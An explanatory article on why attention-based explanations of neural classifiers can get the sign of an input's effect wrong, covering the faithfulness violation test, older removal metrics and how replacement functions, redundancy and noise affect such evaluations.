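# Why explanations of attention models get the sign of an input's effect wrong, and how to choose and check an explanation method

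## What does an attention-based explanation claim, and when is its sign wrong?

An attention-based explanation explains a single prediction by a neural network using the weights the network gave its inputs. It is usually a heatmap over the words of a text or the regions of an image, with a stronger colour for a larger weight. Researchers use these maps to debug models and look for quirks in a dataset, and developers show them to the people who have to act on a prediction. The maps take almost no extra computation because the network computes the weights anyway. But a highlighted word may have counted against the prediction it appears to support, in which case the explanation has the wrong sign.

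Most of the models in this literature are classifiers. A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. An image classifier does the same with regions of the image. The classifier then computes a score for each class and converts the scores into proportions that sum to one. It predicts the class with the largest proportion, and that proportion is its confidence. A sentiment model that assigns 0.85 to "negative" and 0.15 to "positive" predicts negative with a confidence of 0.85, which does not mean that it is right 85% of the time.

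### Attention and two families of model

Attention sits between these two ends. An attention layer, as Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, set it out, works with queries, keys and values, all of them vectors. The query represents what the layer is looking for; in question answering it can be the encoded question. Each token has a key, which the layer compares with the query, and a value, which holds the content that the layer can pass on. The comparison gives every token *i* a score *sᵢ*, and a function named softmax turns the scores of all *N* tokens into attention weights:

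αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N))

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights sum to one, and none can be negative because an exponential is always positive. The layer then multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum to the rest of the network.

Two methods of computing the score are common. Additive attention passes the query and key through a small learned network that includes a tanh function. Scaled dot-product attention multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, sums the products and divides the sum by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Bibal and colleagues report that the two methods generally give the same results.

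In older attention models, an encoder processes the tokens, one attention layer pools the encoder's output, and a final layer computes the class scores. The encoder may be an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes the text in order and keeps a running memory, or a CNN (convolutional neural network), which combines each token with its near neighbours. Such a model has one attention weight per token, so drawing the heatmap is simple. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, stack many attention layers. Each layer has several heads that compute their own weights in parallel, and in self-attention every token has its own query. Getting a single number per token therefore requires choosing which layers to use and how to combine the heads. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, studied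 both families. They used LSTM and CNN encoders for text, and compared two transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, with two simpler attention models for questions about images.

Even in the simple family, the attention layer weights encoded tokens rather than the original words. After an LSTM processes a sentence, the vector at the position of "service" also carries information from the surrounding words, so a highlight on "service" describes that word only loosely. This mixing has a measurable effect. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed attended items from text classifiers one at a time until the prediction changed. Models with recurrent encoders, which pass information along the whole text, kept their prediction for far longer than models whose encoder mixed only neighbouring words or that had no encoder.

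### From a weight to a claim

An attention map becomes an explanation when someone reads the weights as reasons for the model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives the example of a hostile film review that an LSTM model classified as negative. The heatmap highlighted the word "waste", and Jain and Wallace write that it is tempting to conclude that this word was largely responsible for the classification. This reading is common enough to appear in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), which describes attention weights as a direct indication of what is most important to a model, but also urges extreme care in drawing conclusions from them.

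*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined how a language model responds to an instruction not to produce a certain word. In the cases where failures were most common, attention at the moment of decision did not separate failure from compliance: the forbidden word's mention in the instruction received an average attention share of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. The paper cautions that attention weights are a routing signal, not a direct indicator of what information the model uses.

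Someone who concludes that the model predicted "negative" because of "waste" has inferred both that the prediction depended on the word and that the word pushed it towards "negative". The second inference is rarely stated separately, since "because of" already implies it, and this may be part of why it went untested for so long.

Whether such inferences hold is a matter of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's prediction depends on. Plausibility is the degree to which people find the explanation convincing. Faithfulness does not require the model to be right, since, as Serrano and Smith point out, an explanation can faithfully show how a model reached a wrong answer. Some researchers ask only for plausibility. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) cites definitions under which an explanation resembles the story people tell about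 their own past actions, believable but not necessarily accurate. Plausibility may be enough for some purposes, but not for debugging a model or deciding whether to trust it in a particular case. Errors in a plausible explanation are also hard to spot.

### Size and sign

Liu and colleagues split faithfulness into two requirements. Importance correlation means that the size of an explanation weight, the number an explanation method assigns to an input, reflects how much the input matters. Polarity consistency means that the sign of the weight reflects the direction of the input's effect. An input contributes if its presence raises the model's confidence in the predicted class and suppresses if it lowers it. In a plain heatmap, the explanation weight is the attention weight. Other methods combine attention with other quantities, and some of these methods can produce negative weights.

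An explanation can rank inputs correctly by importance and still get the sign of an input's effect wrong. Suppose that a model predicts a class with a confidence of 0.70, and that three tokens have explanation weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Removing the first token changes the confidence by 0.20, removing the second by 0.10, and removing the third by 0.02, so the weights rank the tokens perfectly. But if the confidence rises to 0.90 without the first token, that token was suppressing the prediction, and its positive weight has the wrong sign. This is a polarity violation, which means that the input with the largest explanation weight has an effect opposite to the sign of that weight.

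The same thing happens in trained models. Liu and colleagues removed the 10% of image regions with the highest attention weights from the input to BUTD, one of their simpler attention models for answering questions about images. In numerous cases, the model's confidence in its original answer went up. In many of these, attention closely tracked the importance of the regions, so an explanation's good score for importance does little to rule out a sign error.

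Their text example, which is easier to judge by eye, is a Yelp review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model predicts that the review is negative. "Horrible garbage" contributes to that prediction, whereas "good service" suppresses it, because the model would be more confident in the prediction without that phrase. A faithful signed explanation would therefore give "horrible garbage" a positive weight and "good service" a negative one. Raw attention weights are always positive, so they mark both phrases as support for the negative prediction. A variant that multiplies each attention weight by the length of the token's transformed vector has the same defect, because a length is never negative.

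A developer who took that map literally would conclude that the model treats praise for the service as a complaint, and might try to fix a fault that does not exist. Whether the review counts as a polarity violation in the strict sense depends on which phrase has the largest weight, because Liu and colleagues' violation test examines only that input. If it is "horrible garbage", the test would miss the wrong sign on "good service".

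An attention weight has no sign of its own. It sets how much of a token's value enters the mixture, while the value and the later layers determine which way the token pushes the output. A heatmap captioned "amount of influence, in either direction" would therefore not mislead readers about the sign. But heatmaps seldom have that caption, and Jain and Wallace found a stronger assumption implicit in the literature, that inputs with high attention weights are responsible for the output. Liu and colleagues test that stronger reading when they treat a positive weight as indicating that the token contributes to the output.

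### The dispute of 2019

Two studies published within months of each other began the argument over whether attention explains anything. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of importance, the gradient (how fast the output changes as an input changes) and the leave-one-out effect (how much the output changes when a single input is removed). Agreement was weak for LSTM models. The rank correlation between attention and leave-one-out effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement, averaged 0.34 on film reviews and 0.06 on one class of newsgroup posts. They also found that for many texts they could substitute very different attention weights and change the output by no more than 0.01, so two incompatible heatmaps could accompany practically the same prediction. Serrano and Smith's removal tests also cast doubt on attention. In every model with an encoder, the texts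 where removing items in gradient order changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. They concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that the correlations were weak but objected to how Jain and Wallace had substituted the attention weights. Jain and Wallace had changed a finished model's weights separately for each text, independently of the parameters that normally compute them, so they had not shown that any trained model would attend in that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained new models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This was possible, but when the predictions matched equally closely, the imitating models' attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's substituted weights had. The imitating models' attention was also less useful for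 guiding a simple network that processed each word of a film review without context. That network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an imitating model's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and that whether this suffices depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both positions rest mainly on experiments. Those experiments relied heavily on recurrent encoders.

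These studies measured how much an input matters, not whether it raises or lowers the prediction. Jain and Wallace used the absolute value of the gradient and measured changes in the output by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between class probabilities. With two classes, a fall in confidence from 0.70 to 0.60 and a rise from 0.70 to 0.80 both give a distance of 0.10. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept the same measure. Serrano and Smith used another distance without direction, along with changes of decision. If removing a word leaves the decision unchanged, the word may have been irrelevant or may have been suppressing the prediction. Serrano and Smith noted among their limitations that high attention might mark whatever pushes towards any class, including classes other than the predicted one, but they did not test this. Three years later, Liu and colleagues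 still reported that evaluations of faithfulness had looked only at importance.

### A clinical case

Conflating attention with importance is still common in the clinical AI literature, and the consequences are "not trivial", according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review by Wang, Song and Wang (August 2026). The review's example is a model that estimates the depth of anaesthesia from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. If the model places a high attention weight on a certain moment in the recording, an anaesthesiologist may infer that this moment caused the estimate, but the mathematics does not support that inference.

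The warning draws on Jain and Wallace, so it is again about importance. A sign error would be worse, because the highlighted moment may have pulled the estimate towards light anaesthesia while the model reported deep. A reader of the Yelp review can at least notice that "good service" is an odd reason for a negative verdict, but a stretch of EEG is much harder to check this way. The review article that gives this warning still credits attention with "genuine interpretability" for such recordings, partly because one model gave slow brain waves more weight when it predicted deeper anaesthesia, as expected from physiology. That agreement makes the explanation plausible, but it does not establish that the slow waves moved the model's estimate, or in which direction.

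## How is a sign error detected?

To find out whether an input raises or lowers a model's confidence in a prediction, a researcher can remove the input, run the model again and compare the two confidences. Liu and colleagues built their violation test on this comparison. The test needs no human annotations or correct answers, because the comparison uses only the model's own outputs.

### The violation test

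Let f(x) be the model's confidence in the class it predicts for an input x, and let w(xᵢ) be the explanation weight of the i-th token or image region. The test has three steps:

1. Find the input x* whose explanation weight has the largest absolute value.
2. Replace x*, run the model again, and compute ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*).
3. Count a violation if the weight and ΔC have opposite signs, that is, if w(x*) · ΔC < 0.

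Both confidences are for the class the model predicted from the complete input, even if it predicts a different class without x*. A positive ΔC means x* contributed to the prediction, and a negative ΔC means x* suppressed it. ΔC is the signed leave-one-out effect of the top-weighted input. The violation rate is the share of tested examples that show a violation.

Suppose a model classifies a review as negative with a confidence of 0.81, and an explanation gives its largest weight, 0.42, to the word "service". Without that word, the confidence rises to 0.88, so ΔC = 0.81 − 0.88 = −0.07. The example counts as a violation because the weight is positive but ΔC is negative. If the confidence had fallen to 0.74 instead, ΔC would have been 0.07 and the positive weight would have been correct. With a weight of −0.42, the first case would be correct and the second would be a violation.

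The absolute value in the first step matters only for methods that can produce negative weights. If the weights are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the test applies to the first input because its weight has the largest absolute value, and the explanation passes if removing that input raises the confidence. Raw attention weights are never negative, so a violation always means that the most attended input suppressed the prediction.

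Liu and colleagues report ΔC for some answers from BUTD, the image model in their removal experiment, which took out the top 10% of regions rather than a single one. ΔC was −0.12 when the model answered "donut" to the question of what a girl is eating, and −0.08 when it answered "bat" to the question of what a player is holding. In both cases the model was more confident of its answer without the regions that the heatmap highlighted. For two other answers, "roses" and "powder", ΔC was 0.07 and 0.16, so the highlighted regions did contribute to those answers.

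### Models, tasks and methods

The study covered six tasks and nine datasets. The tasks included rating the sentiment of a review on a five-point scale and assigning a news article to a topic. In paraphrase detection, the model decides whether two questions have the same meaning, and in natural language inference, it decides how two sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other. Each bAbI-1 question requires one supporting fact from a short text. In visual question answering, the model answers a question about an image by choosing from a fixed list of well over a thousand answers.

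| Task | Dataset | Classes | Training examples | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | SST | 5 | 6,355 | Four text models |
| Sentiment analysis | Yelp | 5 | 650,000 | Four text models |
| Topic classification | AGNews | 4 | 101,998 | Four text models |
| Topic classification | 20News | 20 | 10,833 | Four text models |
| Paraphrase detection | QQP | 2 | 327,460 | Four text models |
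| Natural language inference | SNLI | 3 | 549,367 | Four text models |
| Question answering | bAbI-1 | 20 | 10,000 | Four text models |
| Visual question answering | VQA 2.0 | 3,130 | 411,272 | StrongBaseline, BUTD, VisualBERT, LXMERT |
| Visual question answering | GQA | 1,842 | 943,000 | VisualBERT, LXMERT |

The four text models pair an LSTM or a CNN encoder with additive or scaled dot-product attention. Four image models bring the total to eight architectures, which give 34 combinations of model and dataset. Only four of these combinations involve a transformer, and all four are visual question answering, so the study includes no text-only transformer. Any difference between its averages for transformers and simpler models could therefore come from the task as well as the architecture.

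The image models also differ in what counts as an input. StrongBaseline divides the picture into a grid, whereas the other three use regions around objects that a separate detector found. Removing one input can therefore remove a whole object for BUTD but only part of an object for StrongBaseline.

Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods. Five of them work on every model:

- raw attention;
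- attention × gradient, which multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to that weight;
- attention × input norm, the variant with vector lengths from the Yelp example;
- input × gradient, which leaves attention out and multiplies the input itself by its gradient;
- integrated gradients, which adds up the input's gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input to the actual one.

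The other four methods are only for transformers. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers. Partial LRP traces an output score back through the network with layer-wise relevance propagation, then averages the resulting relevance scores over the heads of the last layer. Transformer attention attribution multiplies such relevance scores by gradients. Generic attention attribution extends attention × gradient to all layers. Liu and colleagues used only the last attention layer when they applied the first three methods in the list to transformers.

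### Three ways to take an input out

The second step of the test does not specify what "without x*" means. The classifier still needs an input, and a text with x* missing may be unlike anything in its training data. For this reason, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared several replacement functions in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They noted that earlier evaluations typically deleted tokens or replaced them with fixed values. Liu and colleagues followed their suggestions and used three replacement functions.

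Deletion removes the token and closes the gap, which shortens the text. Zeroed attention leaves the token in place but sets its attention weight to 0, so the attention layer passes on none of the token's value. The third function replaces the token with a mask token, which is a placeholder with no content, or replaces an image region with a vector of zeros.

Zeroing the attention on a word and deleting the word are different interventions. In an LSTM model, zeroing the attention on "service" blocks the vector at that position, but the vectors of later words may still carry information about "service" because the encoder has already mixed them. Deletion removes the word before any mixing. The same explanation can therefore violate polarity consistency under one intervention and pass under the other.

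Liu and colleagues averaged all their results over the three functions. This makes a violation rate depend less on the arbitrary choice of function, but the average does not show how often the three disagreed. A rate of 30% could mean that the same 30% of examples failed under every function, or that largely different examples failed under each. Averaging also does not show whether removing inputs distorts the measurement itself.

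### The four older metrics

Researchers were removing inputs to evaluate explanations well before 2022, and Liu and colleagues compared their test with four metrics that do so. Two come from a benchmark for models that supply rationales, meaning snippets of the input offered as the reason for a prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined comprehensiveness as the confidence a model loses without the rationale, and sufficiency as the confidence it loses when it receives nothing but the rationale. If an explanation consists of weights, the top k% of inputs serve as the rationale:

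comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k%)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top k%)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Because the choice of k is arbitrary, DeYoung and colleagues averaged over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Liu and colleagues left out the 1% step. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these were the best possible metrics, and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

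Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) introduced the area under the threshold-performance curve in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They masked 0 to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, in order of decreasing weight, and measured the model's task performance at each step. Their formula for the area uses the loss of performance. Liu and colleagues stopped at 90% and used the remaining performance, so a smaller area is better in their results. If the explanation ranks the important tokens first, performance drops early and the area is small.

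Rank correlation, the fourth metric, originated in Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with leave-one-out effects. For each input, it sums the absolute changes in the class probabilities. It then compares the order of these totals with the order of the absolute explanation weights.

### Why they miss sign errors

Liu and colleagues tested whether the older metrics could detect violations, using the LXMERT model and the GQA dataset. They drew equal numbers of examples at different violation levels, from 0 to 1, and plotted each group's scores on each metric for raw attention, attention × gradient and integrated gradients. (An example's level is the average of its violation results, presumably over the three replacement functions.) The scores were distributed in nearly the same way at every level, including the two extremes. For instance, the sufficiency of raw attention should have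 got worse as the violation level rose, but it didn't. They tested only one model on one dataset, but the way the metrics are constructed gives good reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

Rank correlation ignores the signs of both sets of values it compares, so it would give a perfect score to the earlier explanation that ranked three tokens correctly but had the wrong sign for the first. The area under the threshold-performance curve depends on how well the model does the task. If performance is measured by accuracy, a rise in confidence from 0.81 to 0.88 has no effect because the model still gives the same answer.

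Comprehensiveness and sufficiency keep the sign. DeYoung and colleagues pointed out that a negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the rationale, which they thought would be counter-intuitive if the rationale were the reason for the prediction. If the top k% is one token, comprehensiveness is simply ΔC. So for an explanation with only positive weights, the violation test makes the same measurement but reports its direction separately, whereas comprehensiveness averages it with others.

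Averaging can hide a sign error. Suppose the review from the worked example has 20 tokens, so the top 5% is the single word "service", with a ΔC of −0.07. Suppose also that the model loses 0.11 of confidence without the top 10%, 0.26 without the top 20% and 0.46 without the top half. The explanation's comprehensiveness is the average of these four numbers, 0.19. If "service" had contributed to the prediction instead of suppressing it, with a ΔC of +0.07, and the other numbers were the same, the score would be 0.225. Both scores are well above the average of 0.06 for random weights on the study's simpler models, and nobody would infer a sign error from the lower one. In a review of 100 tokens, even the top 5% contains five words, so no step measures the top-weighted word alone.

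Liu and colleagues give the same explanation. In their plots for LXMERT, inputs with the second-largest positive weight mostly did contribute to the prediction, and the older metrics remove so many inputs together that an error in the first weight is easily missed. The plots also show that in violating examples the top-weighted input had the opposite effect from what its sign indicates. Liu and colleagues count this as evidence that the test works, but they had selected those examples because the effect and the sign disagreed, so the plots could hardly have shown anything else.

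Averaging over examples also loses information. In DeYoung and colleagues' results for a set of articles about clinical trials, attention had an average comprehensiveness of −0.002, practically the same as the −0.001 for random weights. We can't tell from the average whether the highlighted words had almost no effect on the model or had sizeable effects in both directions that cancelled out.

The older metrics can still help in choosing between methods. On the simpler models, Liu and colleagues' averages for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the area under the curve rank the five methods and the random baseline in the same order as the violation rate does, except that integrated gradients and attention × gradient swap first and second place. A developer who had picked a method for such a model by comprehensiveness would have done nearly as well on the sign as one who used the violation rate.

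This shortcut is less safe for transformers. Generic attention attribution and transformer attention attribution ranked first and second of the nine methods by both comprehensiveness and violation rate, but partial LRP ranked third by comprehensiveness and eighth by violation rate. Attention × gradient ranked sixth by comprehensiveness and third by violation rate. So the older metrics miss sign errors in individual predictions for all models, and for transformers they can also rank a method highly when it often makes such errors.

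They are still widely used. *Contribution Weights* (2026) compares several ways of scoring tokens in transformers by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, measured as changes in perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text). *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines both metrics for a fixed number of top inputs and keeps the sign.

*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) evaluates a system that cites tens of features from a patient's record for each prediction. The paper reports sufficiency as 1 − |Δp|, where Δp is the change in the predicted probability, so that a higher value is better for both metrics. This makes the scores easier to read but removes the direction of the change. If the probability shifts by 0.10 when the system receives only the cited features, the score is 0.90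 whether the shift is up or down. However, the study also masks each cited feature individually, which is the measurement needed to check signs.

### What the test leaves out

The violation test checks only the input with the largest explanation weight. In a review of 100 tokens, this leaves 99 weights unchecked, and if the two largest are 0.31 and 0.30, a difference of 0.01 determines which one is tested. Liu and colleagues treat the top weight as representative of the whole explanation. That is defensible for a heatmap whose reader looks mainly at the strongest colour, but a violation rate of 20% does not imply that 20% of the weights have the wrong sign.

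The test also ignores the size of the effect. A ΔC of −0.001 counts as much as one of −0.30, although the first would hardly mislead anyone and the second means that the explanation gets the sign of a major influence wrong. If one method has ten violations of −0.001 over 100 examples and another has five of −0.30, the second has the better violation rate but is more dangerous to rely on. An explanation can also put its largest weight on an input with no effect and still pass, because a ΔC of exactly zero is not a violation. Such an explanation is wrong about importance, so the violation rate has to be used together with a measure of importance.

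When a model has more than two classes, ΔC shows that an input suppressed the predicted class but not which of the other classes it favoured. A developer working on a topic classifier with 20 classes may most want to know which ones it favoured.

A test can cover more of the inputs by removing arbitrary sets of them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) does this for language models, where the inputs are sources in the model's context. It adds up the explanation weights in each set and scores the explanation by how well these sums predict the measured effects of removing the sets. A wrong sign anywhere in the explanation can lower the score. If a source has a weight of 0.4 but suppresses the output by 0.2, the predicted drop in output is too large by 0.6 for every set that contains it, assuming that the effects add up. However, a weight with the right sign but the wrong size also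 lowers the score, so a low score does not show which kind of error caused it.

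## Can the test itself be wrong?

The violation test treats the sign of ΔC as the true direction of an input's effect, but ΔC is a measurement and can be misleading even when the explanation is sound. This can happen when the model has never processed anything like the altered input, when another input supplies the same evidence, when the input's effect depends on its neighbours, or when the effect is too small to have a stable direction. A violation rate includes these cases as well as the real sign errors.

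### Inputs unlike the training data

If a model does worse after part of its input is removed, it may have lost information it needed, or it may be reacting to an input from outside its training distribution. A classifier trained on complete reviews, for example, has learned little about sentences like "The staff were friendly but the was horrible." Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raised this objection to removal tests in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their remedy, remove and retrain, sorts the inputs by estimated importance, removes the top fraction, trains a new model on the altered data and measures how far accuracy falls. They repeated the training five times for each explanation method and each fraction.

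Retraining produces a different model from the one whose prediction needed explaining, and a fall in accuracy over a whole dataset doesn't show the sign of one word's effect. The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the class, which Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) cite in *F-Fidelity* as a reason to avoid the procedure. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurry an explanation is.

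In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal disagree with part of the original objection. They argue that when someone replaces features and a particular trained model's confidence changes, the replacement is clearly the cause. Their own objection is that people take an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output depends partly on the random initial weights and on settings that the developer chose.

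They illustrate this with BERT, a transformer for text, trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word with a mask token always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. Suppose the model classifies "dull" as negative with a confidence of 0.85. If its output for the lone mask token is 0.40 negative, ΔC is 0.45 and "dull" contributes. If a second training run on the same data with a different random seed gives the same prediction for "dull" but 0.90 for the mask token, ΔC is −0.05 and "dull" suppresses.

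Hase and colleagues tested which replacement functions disturb a model least by removing a random 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens from inputs to BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, and comparing the losses in accuracy. Masking the attention and inserting mask tokens reduced accuracy least. With BERT on short film reviews, replacing tokens with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than inserting mask tokens did. With RoBERTa on the same reviews, deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than masking the attention did. The researchers therefore recommend masking the attention or inserting mask tokens for ordinary models, and deleting tokens only for models trained on inputs with missing tokens.

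Liu and colleagues used deletion as one of their three functions, and zero vectors for image regions, but they mention no such training for their models. But the violation test removes only one input, which changes the input far less than removing 20% of a text. So unfamiliar inputs are a bigger worry for a six-word sentence, or for an image where one region covers a whole object, than for a long review.

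### Redundant evidence

Suppose a hotel review contains both "filthy" and "disgusting", and either word is enough for the model to predict "negative". The model's confidence in "negative" is 0.950 with both words, 0.951 without "filthy", 0.948 without "disgusting" and 0.400 without either. An explanation gives "filthy" the largest weight, 0.5. The test computes ΔC = 0.950 − 0.951 = −0.001 and counts a violation.

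Yet "filthy" is strong evidence for the prediction. Once "disgusting" is gone, also removing "filthy" lowers the confidence from 0.948 to 0.400. The −0.001 reflects something incidental, such as the slightly shorter text, and could as easily be +0.001 in another training run.

Changing the replacement function does not solve this problem, because every function leaves "disgusting" in place. Retraining the model does not solve it either. Hooker and colleagues note that if a set of variables is completely redundant, the score may not fall until all of them are removed. Redundancy can also hide real errors, since an explanation that gives "filthy" a negative weight would pass the test here. The problem is probably worst in long texts, where writers tend to repeat their verdict.

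### Inputs that interact

A word's effect can also change direction depending on what stands next to it. Take the review "Not bad, friendly staff", and suppose that a model gives these confidences in "positive":

| Text | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Not bad, friendly staff | 0.80 |
| Not, friendly staff | 0.70 |
| Bad, friendly staff | 0.30 |
| Friendly staff | 0.90 |

Removing "bad" from the full review lowers the confidence from 0.80 to 0.70, so ΔC is 0.10 and "bad" contributes to the positive prediction. If "not" has already been removed, removing "bad" raises the confidence from 0.30 to 0.90, so ΔC is −0.60.

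Some explanation methods, such as the Shapley value, take both contexts into account. The Shapley value averages an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. If we keep "friendly staff" fixed, "bad" gets (0.10 − 0.60)/2 = −0.25 and "not" gets (0.50 − 0.20)/2 = 0.15. The test is applied to "bad" because it has the larger absolute weight. That weight is negative while ΔC is positive, so the test counts a violation.

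Both numbers are correct. ΔC describes what would happen if this word were missing from this review, while the Shapley value also covers a review that nobody wrote. ΔC better describes this one prediction, but a developer who wants to know how the model generally treats "bad" may find the Shapley value of −0.25 more useful. This kind of violation is a disagreement about what the sign should mean, so a better replacement function would not remove it.

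### Effects too small to have a direction

The violation test sets no minimum size for ΔC, so noise also raises the violation rate. Suppose the top-weighted word has a clear effect in 60 of 100 examples, and the explanation gets the sign right in 57 of them. In the other 40, the word has practically no effect, so the sign of ΔC is nearly random and adds about 20 violations. The violation rate is then about 23%, but only 3 percentage points come from real sign errors.

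Results decided by chance pull any violation rate towards 50%, so a method with a rate below 50% looks worse than it is. They also distort comparisons, because a method that often puts its largest weight on irrelevant words has more of these results than one that finds influential words. Part of the difference between their violation rates then reflects how well each method finds important words, which the test was meant to keep separate from whether it gets the sign right.

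Liu and colleagues acknowledge that changes in confidence are an imperfect measure and that noise in the model can affect which examples count as violations. They call such errors unavoidable in current evaluations of explanations. That is too pessimistic about tiny effects, since a minimum size for ΔC would exclude most of them. Some of the changes they report are too large to dismiss as noise, such as the 0.12 rise in confidence in the answer "donut". But their violation rates combine such cases with changes in the third decimal place.

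### How much can the replacement function change the verdict?

In some settings, the choice of replacement function determines whether an explanation looks better than chance. Basu and Chakraborty show this in *ICE*, a March 2026 preprint. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets: SST-2 (short film reviews), IMDB (long film reviews), e-SNLI (natural language inference) and AG News (news topics). They also tested sentiment classification in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. The explanations were attention weights, averaged over all layers and heads, and gradients.

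For each text, Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of tokens with the largest explanation weights and took out the rest. They did this once by deletion and once by retrieval infill, which overwrites each unwanted token with a token from another text in the same dataset, after filtering out words that give away the label. They then computed how much of the model's original score survived:

retention = (score with the kept tokens − score with empty input) / (original score − score with empty input)

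They did the same for 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. An explanation with a win rate below 50% is worse than random, and Basu and Chakraborty count a rate above 55% as positive evidence.

Their example is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model classifies as positive with a score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for empty input. Attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, a retention of 0.22/0.28 = 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Infilling them instead produces "gorgeous a seductive an", with a score of 0.61, a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

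With seven models and four English datasets, there are 28 settings for attention. In five of them, switching from deletion to infill moved the win rate across the 55% line:

| Model | Dataset | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2 2.6B | AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
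| Llama 3.2 3B | e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |

The last row has the largest gap, at 44 points, but most gaps were much smaller. On the three datasets of short texts, the median difference between deletion and infill was 1.7 points and the mean was 4.6. Deletion gave the higher win rate in 67% of those settings. For Qwen 2.5 7B on e-SNLI, the two win rates were almost equal, at 77.3% and 77.5%.

Text length seems to matter. On the long IMDB reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models, and for Llama 3.2 it raised attention's win rate from 71.3% to 91.8%. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged input, whereas infill preserves its length.

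Which explanation does better depends partly on the task. Under deletion, attention beat gradients on SST-2 for all seven models, while the two were close on IMDB. On e-SNLI, the better explanation depended on both the model and the replacement function. For Llama 3.2, attention had a slightly higher win rate under deletion, at 86.4% against 83.7%, but under infill attention fell to 42.6% while gradients stayed at 83.4%. Gradients had the highest win rate in the English results, with Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, at 97.2% under deletion and 90.1% under infill. Attention generally did better on AG News, with Mistral 7B as the main exception.

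Under deletion, 18 of the 56 English settings, counting attention and gradients separately, had a win rate below 50% against random tokens. Fourteen of these involved gradients, which often gave the largest weight to a function word at the start of the sentence. In one example, the gradient explanation selected "a" and ignored "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive". Nine of the 18 win rates lie between 45% and 50%, and several of these may be no worse than chance, because the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty publish for other settings extend about two to six points either way.

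Without a random baseline, removing almost any input can seem to support an explanation. Basu and Chakraborty also scored 120 settings in which the inputs were steps of a model's written reasoning instead of words. They compared win rates with raw comprehensiveness, counting 0.5 or more as a pass. The two measures disagreed in 44% of settings, and in 92% of those disagreements the setting passed only on comprehensiveness. For one model with 70 billion parameters, comprehensiveness on a sentiment task was 0.86 but the win rate was 20%, because removing random steps did as much damage as removing the supposedly important ones.

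In the other languages, the lowest win rate for attention was 12.0%, for DeepSeek on German under infill, compared with 43.2% under deletion. The highest was 82.7%, for Qwen on German under deletion, compared with 70.1% under infill. Switching from deletion to infill lowered the win rate for Llama 3.1 from 49.1% to 37.3% on Chinese and from 63.4% to 44.8% on Arabic, but raised it for GPT-2 on Arabic from 62.4% to 71.7%. DeepSeek produced no valid output for Hindi and Chinese under infill, or for Arabic under deletion.

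The datasets differ as well as the languages, so these figures do not show that attention is more faithful in some languages than in others. When Basu and Chakraborty machine-translated the English reviews into German, GPT-2's win rate was 34.1%, compared with 52.4% on original German texts. The preprint also reports inconsistent win rates for attention with GPT-2 on French, giving 15.8% in the main results and 49.0% in a separate analysis that also keeps 20% of the tokens. The win rate for attention also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 43.4% to 72.7% over five prompts for GPT-2 on SST-2.

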